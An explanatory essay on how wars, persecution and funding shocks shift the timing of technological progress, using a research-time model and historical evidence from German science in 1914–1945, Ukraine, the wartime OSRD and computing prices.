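# How wars, collapse and suppressed research change the timing of technological progress

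## Calendar time and research time

Technology forecasters estimate when a technology will exist or reach some level of performance, usually as a calendar date or a number of years. But progress depends on the research people do in that time, which requires money, equipment and access to other researchers' findings. A forecaster who predicts that a technology will take thirty years is therefore also predicting, usually without saying so, how much research people will do in those years. A war, an economic collapse or a hostile government can make that second prediction wrong even if the forecaster judged the difficulty of the technology correctly.

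METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a good example because it states its assumptions. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The note's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development work is in 2032. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumed that human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year afterwards. He also assumed that compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems and to experiment on them) grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Kwa's forecast is conditional. He expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

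Kwa gives no probability for a war or any other outside shock. Few AI forecasters do, according to the online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. The essay argues that leaving such shocks out of a model can be reasonable, but that forecasters should say when they have done so and should estimate the chance of a shock when it is significant.

### Measuring time in research

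Call everything that goes into research in a given year its research input: researchers, money, equipment, computing power and access to others' results. Pick a baseline year and set its input to 1. Then $r(t)$ is the research input at time $t$ relative to the baseline year, and the effective research time that has passed by year $T$ is

$$\int_0^T r(t)\,dt .$$

A year at half the baseline input counts as half a research year, and a year at double the baseline counts as two. A milestone that needs $R$ research years arrives when the accumulated total reaches $R$. Some forecasters use versions of this unit, such as researcher-years or years of research without AI help.

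In an invented example, a technology needs 30 research years, and work proceeds at the baseline rate for the first ten years. Then a disruption (an event that pushes research input below the level it would otherwise have had) cuts input to 40% of the baseline for five years. Input then recovers to 90% and stays there. The field completes 10 research years by year 10, and the five years at 40% add 2 more, for a total of 12 by year 15. The remaining 18 take 20 calendar years at 90%, so the technology arrives in year 35.

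Of the five years' delay, three come from the disruption itself, which lasts five years and removes 60% of research input in each. The other two come from the lasting loss, meaning the part of the fall in research input that remains after the event is over. This loss is only 10% of input, but it continues for 20 years.

American fusion planners once worked in nearly these terms. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), gave a range of dates for a demonstration fusion power plant, each tied to a level of funding. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the plant starts up.

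| Programme | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | not given |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The programmes with target dates of 1993 and 2005 cost almost the same despite the twelve-year gap, as one would expect if fusion needed a roughly fixed amount of research, which the government could fund quickly or slowly. The slow programme costs slightly more because its operating costs run for longer. The crash programme doesn't fit this pattern, since it costs $5.4 billion more than the accelerated one and finishes only about three years earlier. More than half of the extra money pays for machines that test alternative reactor designs.

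Nobody carried out these plans. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* recounts that Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but the government never implemented the law's provisions, and fusion funding fell. Because the target date depended on funding that was never provided, the missing power plant is not much evidence about whether $15 billion would have been enough.

### Kinds of delay

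How late a milestone comes depends on the shape of the shortfall as well as its size.

In a pause, input drops and then returns to its old path, and the delay stays the same from then on. If input in the invented example had recovered to 100% in year 15, the technology would have arrived in year 33, and every later milestone would also have come three years late.

A permanently lower level does more damage the further away the milestone is. At 90% of baseline, 18 research years take 20 calendar years, and 90 research years take 100. This holds for a flat baseline, though. If research input was going to grow anyway, a permanent cut costs at most about as long as growth needs to make up the difference. With growth of 4% a year, losing a tenth of all input for good sets a field back by a little over two and a half years. If input grew 2.6-fold every year, as METR assumes for compute until 2029,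 the same cut would cost about six weeks. (Both figures are illustrations, and treat research as having a single input.)

A slower growth rate is much worse, because the gap keeps widening. If, for example, research input grows 2% a year instead of 5%, a milestone 30 research years away arrives after about 23 years rather than 18, but one 100 research years away arrives after about 55 years rather than 36.

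Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. They use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that harder milestone remains to be made when the slowdown begins. They call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it depends on the contestable assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms.

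Losing existing knowledge differs from all of these because it removes research that people have already done. If the disruption in the invented example had also destroyed four research years' worth of results, the field would have had to repeat that work. At 90% input, this would take about another four and a half years, and the technology would arrive in year 39.

### How a shock reaches research

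Shocks affect research in several ways. War and persecution remove researchers, who die, enlist, emigrate or lose their posts, and the students who would have replaced them never train. Bombing destroys equipment, and a blockade or export ban can make it impossible to buy more. Governments and firms cut funding. Borders, censors and broken postal services stop researchers from exchanging results. Authorities can also forbid work on a subject while leaving the scientists, laboratories and overall budget in place.

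Nobody observes $r(t)$ directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating the returns to research, that economists usually measure input in dollars or full-time researchers. Either measure can mislead. A count of software researchers misses growth in the computing power they use for experiments. Doubling spending may not double the research done, since it can push up prices and the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. These measures can also miss shocks, because budgets don't show a ban on publishing and headcounts don't show a lack of working instruments.

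The channels also recover at different speeds. A legislature can restore a budget in a year, but training a new physicist takes most of a decade. A shock that mainly reduces the number of researchers should therefore cause more lasting loss than an equally deep one that only cuts funding, unless the cuts last long enough for researchers to leave.

### The ideas equation

Effective research time treats half the input as half the progress. Economists who study innovation use a more general rule:

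$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}\,E^{\,l}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $E$ is research input, and $b$ and $l$ are positive constants (written β and λ in the literature). Under this rule, the speed of progress depends on how much research people are doing and how far the technology has already come. The economist Charles Jones introduced the rule in 1995, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reviews what the data imply about it.

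The exponent $l$ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the research input doubles the speed if $l$ is 1, but has a smaller effect if $l$ is below 1, because some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study of AI software by the research organisation Forethought, uses 0.6.

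The exponent $b$ measures how much harder ideas get to find. Jones's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The doublings stayed regular from the early 1970s to about 2010, but by the end each one took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. This implies a $b$ of only about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gives a $b$ of about 3, taking $l$ as 1.

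Under the equation, $A^b$ rises at a rate proportional to $E^l$, so a technology reaches a given level when the integral of $E^l$ over time reaches a fixed amount. The exponent $b$ therefore helps determine how many research years a milestone needs, and $l$ determines how much each year counts. Plain effective research time is the case where $l$ equals 1.

The plain measure overstates the delay when duplication is common. With $l$ at 0.6 in the invented example, the five years at 40% input count as 2.9 research years instead of 2, because the researchers who stopped work were partly duplicating the work of those who carried on. Each later year at 90% input counts as 0.94. The technology arrives shortly after year 33, about three years late rather than five.

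The loss of progress also differs from the loss of effort because of $b$. Suppose research input is growing steadily and a shock permanently removes a tenth of it. If $l$ is 1, the technology's long-run level is about 3.5% below its old path when $b$ is 3, and about 41% below when $b$ is 0.2. The delay in years is the same in both cases, but the technology with the low $b$ improves faster, so it loses more progress for each year of delay.

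Jones calls this a level effect, meaning that the technology stays behind but its growth rate eventually returns to normal, though this can take a long time. In his calculations, an economy growing at 2% with a long-run rate of 1% needs 14 years to close half the gap between the two rates if $b$ is 3, and 203 years if $b$ is 0.2. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the equivalent time for AI is a few months, because its inputs are growing so quickly.

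None of these exponents is well measured. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming $l$ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Poor measures are a more likely explanation than useless research. Input and output also tend to rise together for decades, which probably makes their relationship harder to estimate. Sudden drops in research input are rare exceptions to this pattern, which makes them unusually informative.

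### Research years are not interchangeable

The main weakness of the measure is that it adds up years as if their order did not matter. Taken literally, it implies that one year at thirty times the baseline input would produce as much progress as thirty ordinary years. Setting $l$ below 1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a large enough surge in input could still finish any project in a week.

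Trammell (2026) objects to the standard models on this ground in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find the improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and a large group of researchers has to divide the work and combine the results. Trammell proposes that the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the means of using that much input at once.

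He thinks raw input has usually been the scarcer of the two. If so, research years are a fair first estimate of how much past cuts delayed progress. They are a much worse guide to catching up, because a country that has lost five years of research can't expect to recover them by spending five years' budget in one.

Fusion shows how the problem arises with equipment. ERDA's aggressive programme for tokamaks, the leading reactor design, planned four machines in sequence: a test reactor in 1981, a prototype or ignition reactor later in the decade, an experimental power reactor by the early 1990s and a demonstration plant in 1998. Designers needed results from one machine to settle the plans for the next. ERDA estimated that a four-year delay in choosing the second machine, from 1979 to 1983, could delay the demonstration plant by six years, from 1998 to 2004, within the same funding programme.

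Two disruptions that reduce research input by the same amount can therefore cause very different delays. Stopping the only machine whose results everyone else is waiting for can delay the field by the length of the stoppage or more, while closing one of several laboratories doing similar work may barely delay it.

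## European science cut off, dismissed and bombed, 1914 to 1945

European science suffered three sudden losses between 1914 and 1945. The First World War and the boycott that followed it cut scientists off from results abroad, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome researchers, and Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. Each loss affected some fields and departments severely and others very little. Economists have used these differences to estimate how much each kind of loss reduced research, and for how long.

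### The boycott of German science

Science before 1914 was very international, and Germany was at its centre, with more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war divided scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, published a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions in Belgium. Chemists on both sides worked on poison gas. After the war, Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which kept scientists from the defeated countries out of international associations and most conferences. The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

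Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured delays in journal deliveries using the date stamps that Harvard librarians put on journals as they arrived. Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in 1923, and the delay did not return to near normal until 1927. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27 during the war. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, organisers excluded Germans from all congresses in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925.

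Iaria and colleagues measured how much knowledge still got through by studying citations in papers from 160 leading journals. They used worldwide directories of professors to identify each author's country, then sorted each paper's references to research from the previous five years by whether the work came from the author's own country, another country on the same side, or the enemy side. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they report as a decline of about 85%.

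That percentage is easy to misread. It takes the change in the gap between enemy and home citations and divides it by the prewar enemy share, so it includes the rise in home citations as well as the fall in enemy ones. (On the same basis, citations to the top 1% of enemy research fell by 131%, which is impossible for a share taken on its own.) But the three shares add up to one, so the published yearly estimates also imply approximate levels:

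| Origin of the recent research cited | Before the war | End of the war and early boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 61% | 78% |
| Other countries on the same side | 14% | 14% |
| Enemy side | 26% | 7% |

At its lowest, the enemy share was about 70% below its pre-war level. Averaged over 1914 to 1930, the fall was closer to half.

Scientists seem to have cited fewer recent enemy papers because they didn't know about them, rather than out of spite. If they had been refusing to cite enemy work, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, which they had already read. Iaria and colleagues found no such drop. The results also hardly change without chemists, whose weapons work had caused the most resentment, and scientists in neutral countries went on citing foreign research as before.

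### What lost access did to output

To isolate the effect of losing access to enemy research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on it with fields that had depended on research at home. A simple comparison of output before and after 1914 would also have captured the war's other effects on research, such as conscripted students and weapons projects.

Their main example compares American biochemists with American biologists. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' prewar citations to frontier research were to work from countries that became the enemy, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups worked in the same country during the same war, but the biochemists depended much more on the German journals that stopped coming.

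The estimates imply that after 1914 an American biochemist published about 0.15 fewer papers a year in leading journals relative to a biologist, a reduction of roughly a third. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, the reduction was 55% relative to a field that relied only on frontier research from its own country.

Most of the damage came from losing access to the very best research. Output fell about twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of enemy papers, ranked by citations up to the present day, as among those who had relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, it also fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-median productivity as among the rest.

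A drop in the number of papers need not mean less progress, since the missing ones could have been the least important, so Iaria and colleagues used three other measures. Exposed scientists produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific words in the titles of their papers, a rough measure of new concepts ("isotope" and "superconductor" both entered titles in this period). A search through the text of 2.5 million American patents from 1920 to 1979 showed that exposed scientists had also introduced fewer of the new words that inventors later used. This last result is the closest the study comes to measuring the timing of technology, and it suggests that the lost access affected applications decades later.

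The loss also lasted longer than the boycott. German journals were arriving at Harvard almost normally by 1927, but the exposed scientists had still not caught up with their colleagues in 1930, when the data end. If output was one third lower from 1915 to 1930, each biochemist would have lost a little over five years of output, even though the journals were never more than about a year and a half late.

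There is good evidence that losing access to enemy research reduced scientists' output. The result holds after controlling for deaths and for combat on a country's territory, and obituaries of more than 6,500 scientists show that those who had relied on enemy research did not die at a higher rate. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side also published less, though the estimated effect is about half as large and not statistically significant. On the main measure, the difference between the two effects could be chance (p = 0.136), so the evidence that losing enemy research hurt more than the milder interruption between allies is only suggestive.

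For a forecaster, the bigger limitation is that the study measures a gap between two groups. Anything that slowed all scientists equally doesn't affect that gap, so the one-third figure doesn't measure how far biochemistry fell behind, let alone science as a whole. The study does show that the usual measures of research input can fail badly. American biochemistry had kept its professors and laboratories, so counting either would have missed most of the problem.

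### Dismissals and bombing

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a new law required civil servants "who are not of Aryan descent" to retire. The law applied to professors, who were civil servants in Germany, and also covered people whose politics the government distrusted. The dismissals spread to Austrian universities after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, and Waldinger counts Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber among them. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed the facilities of some universities and left others untouched.

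Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals and the bombing to separate the effect of good scientists from the effect of good facilities. This is usually very hard because strong departments attract strong scientists, who attract money for better laboratories. These shocks broke the link, because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, and the bombs fell on some university towns and missed others. Waldinger compared departments that lost staff with departments that did not, and bombed departments with intact ones, before and after each shock.

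In the short run, a department's output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread in output) when it lost 10% of its scientists, and by 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly fifty years after the law.

The loss of these scientists had lasting effects, even though nearly all of them would have retired well before 1980 and universities could fill their posts. The replacements were weaker scientists. Star scientists are important for attracting other successful scientists, so a department that lost its stars also lost much of its ability to replace them, and each weak appointment made the next good one harder. The colleagues who stayed did not become noticeably less productive, which rules out the other obvious explanation, that they had depended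 on the dismissed scientists for ideas. However, doctoral students in departments that had dismissed high-quality mathematicians went on to worse careers.

Waldinger estimated that, over the whole period, the dismissals reduced publications in top journals by 33.5% and the bombing reduced them by 5.7%. As an illustration, if these losses are averages over the 47 years from 1933 to 1980, a department affected by the dismissals lost about 16 years of the output it would otherwise have produced. A bombed department lost two or three years of output, depending on whether the count starts in 1944 or 1933.

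The dismissals therefore did far more harm than a headcount would predict. If research input is the number of scientists, a 15% cut should reduce output by at most 15%. Under the ideas equation, with an exponent of 0.6 to account for duplicated work, the reduction should be only about 9%. Once universities had filled the posts, a headcount would show no loss. These predictions assume that scientists are interchangeable, but the government had dismissed some of the best in the world, and the lasting loss was in the quality of the people who came after them.

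The totals do not show whether money is better spent on faculty or buildings, because replacing ten per cent of a department's faculty may not cost the same as replacing ten per cent of its buildings. They may also overstate the loss to German science as a whole, because they depend on what happened in the departments used for comparison. If a good chemist avoided a damaged department and joined an undamaged German one, the comparison counts the second department's gain as part of the first one's loss.

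### Emigrants and the world's loss

The same problem is much larger for the world as a whole. A forecast of when a technology will first exist anywhere depends on worldwide research, and a chemist who moves from Berlin to Pittsburgh still contributes to that research.

Most of the dismissed chemists continued working. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) covers all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, which dismissed 93 of them (17.4%). Of those 93, 26 became professionally active in the United States, 26 in Britain, and smaller numbers in Latin America, Turkey, Palestine and elsewhere. These groups total at least 84. At face value, the world lost the work of about nine of the 535 chemists, or less than 2%, while the German and Austrian universities lost more than a sixth.

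Emigrant scientists had trouble getting visas, and antisemitism was common among American universities and employers. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Neuberg, who had named biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Emigrants in the United States together received fewer than five American patents a year until 1940, and about ten a year from then until the early 1950s. The slow start was partly due to the ordinary delay between applying for a patent and getting it, and probably also to years lost in finding work.

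Moser and colleagues focused on how the emigrants affected other inventors. They counted patents by American inventors, excluding the emigrants' own, in 166 classes of technology where German or Austrian academic chemists held American patents. In 60 of these classes, at least one of the chemists' patents belonged to an emigrant to the United States. The other 106 served as the comparison.

| Technology classes | American patents per class per year, 1920–1932 | After 1933 |
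|---|---|---|
| With emigrant patents | 149 | 287 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218 | 249 |

They attribute a 31% increase to the emigrants' arrival, after adjusting for the age of each technology, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to pool patents.

Because the emigrants may have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. The chemists had not chosen these fields by predicting which American industries would grow after 1933. This method gives a larger increase, 71%, perhaps because discrimination had kept emigrants out of the most promising fields. An increase is likely, but its size is uncertain. The estimates weaken when each class is allowed its own prior growth trend, and many of the yearly effects are then no longer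 statistically significant, although they remain significant taken together. The largest effects also come in the 1950s and early 1960s, after a wartime surge in American research money that may have favoured some of the same fields.

The increase came from new inventors whom the emigrants drew into these fields, and most of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans who were already patenting in these fields did not become more productive. The emigrants' collaborators became especially active after 1940, and the collaborators' own collaborators were still patenting more in the 1960s.

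The American gain looks like the German decline in reverse. German departments that lost their best scientists could no longer attract good successors, while American fields that gained some of those scientists attracted people who would otherwise have done something else. Much of what Germany lost therefore moved to the United States.

No one has calculated the net effect of the dismissals on world science. The German losses are measured in journal articles across several sciences and the American gains in chemical patents, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The American figures also exclude physics, because the emigrant physicists who worked on the atomic bomb produced knowledge that was often secret and seldom patented. I think the dismissals delayed world science by much less than the 16 department-years suggest, and possibly by very little in fields where the emigrants found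 work quickly.

### Ukraine since 2022

Emigration is also the main worry in Ukraine, where Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 exposed scientists to all three kinds of loss at once. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) gives early evidence on each. Damage to buildings was widespread, with destruction at 22 of the country's top 100 universities. Joint work with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%. The number of papers with a Ukrainian author fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022.

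Nobody knows how many scientists left. Ganguli and Waldinger looked up 535 of the most published researchers at the top 100 universities and found that 5.4% had since published under a foreign affiliation. The Ukrainian science ministry estimated that 10% of all researchers had left, and a survey in early 2023 gave 18.9%. The publication count misses researchers who have moved but not yet published from their new address, and survey respondents may not be typical. Martial law barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, so emigration may have been lower than in a war without such a rule.

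Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that the loss of people and of international cooperation explains most of the fall in papers, and that damage to buildings had only a minor effect so far. This fits the short-run German pattern, but it is a weak test of the long run because their data end in May 2023 and the German dismissals were striking for what happened decades later.

The 10% figure is also provisional, with errors in both directions. Papers take months to appear, so many of those published in 2022 reported research from before the invasion, which hides part of the decline. Scientists who moved abroad often kept their Ukrainian affiliation, so some of the output counted as Ukrainian came from laboratories in other countries. But the database was still adding papers from 2022 at the time of the count, which could make the decline look larger than it was. Waldinger is also an author of both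 this study and all the main studies of the German losses, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Whether Ukraine's loss of scientists becomes permanent depends largely on whether those who left return. Few emigrants returned after earlier wars, and the first to settle abroad tend to attract colleagues. Ganguli and Waldinger therefore favour grants and remote fellowships from foreign institutions for scientists who stay in Ukraine, and funding to help emigrants return after the war.

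### Research that depends on costly equipment

The German universities recovered from bombing because they could replace what they had lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that ordinary laboratory space and basic equipment are readily available on the market, and they see Waldinger's result as consistent with this. Recovery may still have taken up to 16 years after the war, since the finding is only that bombed departments had caught up by 1961.

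Waldinger warns that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so the historical result may not hold today. Money alone does not replace a machine that only a few groups know how to build. If it takes ten years to build, its users lose up to ten years of experiments, even if they all survive. Later machines may also be delayed, as in the fusion programme. Computing faces the same problem with chip factories.

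The distinction between losing people and losing buildings is also less clear when the buildings hold specialised equipment. Any city has builders who can repair a bombed lecture hall, but replacing a destroyed accelerator takes the physicists and engineers who understood it. If they have emigrated or found other work, the loss of equipment can last as long as the loss of people did in Germany.

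## American research money: the surge of the 1940s and the cuts since 2025

Changes in funding are a more ordinary influence on research than dismissals or bombing. During the Second World War, the US federal government went from paying for very little outside research to funding a large share of the country's invention. Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to cut research spending sharply. Patent records show what happened to invention 25 years after the wartime surge. The recent cuts are too new to study this way, so economists have examined old grants to see what a smaller budget would have removed.

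### The wartime research office

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) describe the war effort as the largest shock to research and development in American history. Before the war, foundations and industry paid for most academic research, and many academics disliked public funding because they feared for their freedom. In June 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a committee for military research. A year later the government expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

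The First World War had drawn scientists out of their laboratories, but in the Second, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) mostly paid universities and firms to do the research. It issued more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the wartime peak, government money supported the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or today. OSRD contractors developed radar and mass-produced penicillin, did the early work on the atomic bomb, and made advances in jet propulsion, malaria treatment and electronic computing.

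The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which hosted the main radar laboratory, wrote in 1946 that five years of furious work had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years". Taken literally, that means radar reached its 1945 state twenty years early. But MIT was praising its own laboratory, and nobody can observe what radar researchers would have done in peacetime.

### What the surge did to later invention

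Gross and Sampat used patents to look for lasting effects. They collected the records of every OSRD contract and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the office had funded. They divided American patenting into clusters of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from OSRD research. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low shares.

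This comparison would be misleading if the OSRD had picked places and technologies that were about to grow anyway. But it chose projects for their use in the war rather than their commercial promise. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for a future war. Before 1940, patenting also grew at about the same rate in the clusters that later received a lot of OSRD work as in those that received little.

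By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none. In a field where patenting grows 5% a year, for example, a 50% lead equals about eight years of growth. Gross and Sampat report that doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They appear to have taken these percentages directly from the coefficients of a regression in logarithms. If so, the correct figures are about 15% and 23%.

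The lasting gains took years to appear. In Middlesex County, where MIT and Harvard had wartime radar laboratories, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell to their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar level. Anyone assessing the programme in the late 1940s would have concluded that its effect on the county was over.

The money seems to have worked by starting local concentrations of skilled people and firms, which then grew without it. Most of the growth came from organisations that had never held an OSRD contract, including local firms that took up new fields, firms that moved in from elsewhere and firms with no earlier patents. Growth was similar in clusters that received a lot of government funding after the war and those that received little, so continued funding doesn't explain it. Later patents that cited OSRD inventions don't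 explain it either. The effect was about twice as large where there was a leading university. It was confined to counties already in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s, and electronics accounted for most of it.

Some of this growth was probably research that would have happened elsewhere without the OSRD. Clusters with only a little OSRD work patented less after the war, and moving an electronics laboratory from one county to another does not make any technology arrive sooner. The main comparison also adjusts for nationwide changes in total patenting but not in each technology, so its estimate of the OSRD's effect would include part of any electronics boom that was coming anyway.

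After the war, patenting in the technologies with the most OSRD funding grew over 50% more at the American patent office than at the British and French offices, relative to technologies with no OSRD funding. If the electronics boom had other causes, it should have appeared in Britain and France too, unless war damage had set back their electronics more than their other industries. The surge in funding therefore probably made American electronics advance sooner. It is less clear that it increased invention as a whole, because the OSRD was shorter of talented researchers than of money, and radar work took physicists away from other research.

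### The case that the war slowed progress

The economist Alexander Field argues that mobilisation did the American economy's productive capacity more harm than good. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in manufacturing fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. At these rates, manufacturing productivity was nearly a fifth below its 1941 level in 1945 and still about 9% below it in 1948. Field (2008), in *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, reports that productivity across the private non-farm economy grew between 1941 and 1948, but more slowly than before or after.

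His explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and then switch back. Workers became much better at building bombers and ships, but most of what they learned applied only to those products, and the country stopped making many of them as soon as the war ended. Field also argues that the war interrupted a run of innovation in the 1930s. Rockoff points out in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that Field had earlier found that productivity rose during the Great Depression. Technical progress therefore need not slow when output falls.

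Many economists have held the opposite view of the war, including Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that wartime mobilisation laid the foundations for postwar growth (Field 2017, *The Impact of World War II*).

Field's figures are compatible with a large effect of the OSRD. Productivity in 1945 depended on how well factories made that year's products, while radar research affected what they made ten or twenty years later. His series also stop in 1948, before patenting in Middlesex County rose sharply. Gross and Sampat compared clusters with one another, so their method could not detect a slowdown that affected the whole economy. If both findings are right, the war advanced the technologies that the armed forces wanted and held back some that they didn't. A forecaster who treats a war as a single cut to research input would misjudge both groups of technologies.

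### Experience or the passage of time

Wartime production is also an unusually good test of whether costs fall because producers gain experience or simply because time passes. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. In peacetime, production usually grows steadily, so this total rises steadily with time and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs may be a cause of higher production rather than a result of it.

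Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the war to get around both problems. The United States ordered tanks and aircraft according to military need rather than price, and production rose very fast and then dropped. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was building 400 a month by September. Output had fallen steeply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

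Their basic model is

$$\log c_t = k - g\,t - w \log Z_t$$

where $c_t$ is the unit cost at time $t$, $Z_t$ is the number of units made so far and $k$ is a constant. The constant $g$ is the rate at which costs fall with time alone, and $w$ measures the effect of experience. They estimated the model on three sets of American military data.

| Data | Average fall per month | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
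|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the army | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. The labour figures are the most reliable. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect.

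These results help explain how each weapon could become cheaper while manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Factories learned quickly, but they had switched to products they had little experience making.

The half of progress that the model attributes to time includes everything other than experience with the particular product, such as better materials, improvements in other industries and research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, and federal research was growing very fast. If a single factory closed for a year, these other sources would keep reducing its costs after it reopened. A war or collapse that also closed the laboratories and suppliers would stop much of this progress, so the even split does not mean that half of all progress would survive any disruption.

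### Computing prices through two world wars

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, is associated with the strongest claim that outside events don't affect technological progress. His best-known chart shows how much computing power a dollar buys, beginning with the machines used for the 1890 US census. The speaker who presented the chart at Transcendent Man, a live event with Kurzweil, called it smooth and predictable "through thick and thin, through war and peace", and listed both world wars and the Great Depression. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) gives the rate as a doubling every two years, with a doubling every year over the most recent 35 years. If outside events had no effect, effective research time would be a poor measure for computing, because progress would depend on calendar time whatever happened to research.

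The longest careful price series does not support the claim. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of calculation on machines ranging from nineteenth-century calculators to modern computers. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the price would fall by 29% a year.

| Period | Average fall in price per year |
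|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

(Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, converted here to ordinary percentages.) The fall before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. A second method, which compares typical machines from different periods, also gives only about 1% a year between the late nineteenth century and 1900–1939. The break came during the Second World War. The best estimate is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

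Kurzweil's chart is therefore wrong about the war, since progress sped up. Electronic computers appeared in these years, and the OSRD funded some of the early work. The timing suggests that the war made cheap computing arrive earlier, though it can't show how much earlier. Engineers were already building faster machines from relays by 1939, and electronic ones might have followed soon in peacetime.

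The roboticist Moravec (1998) estimates in *Robot* that calculating speed rose a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus finds that the best prewar machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They agree that the pace quickened during the war.

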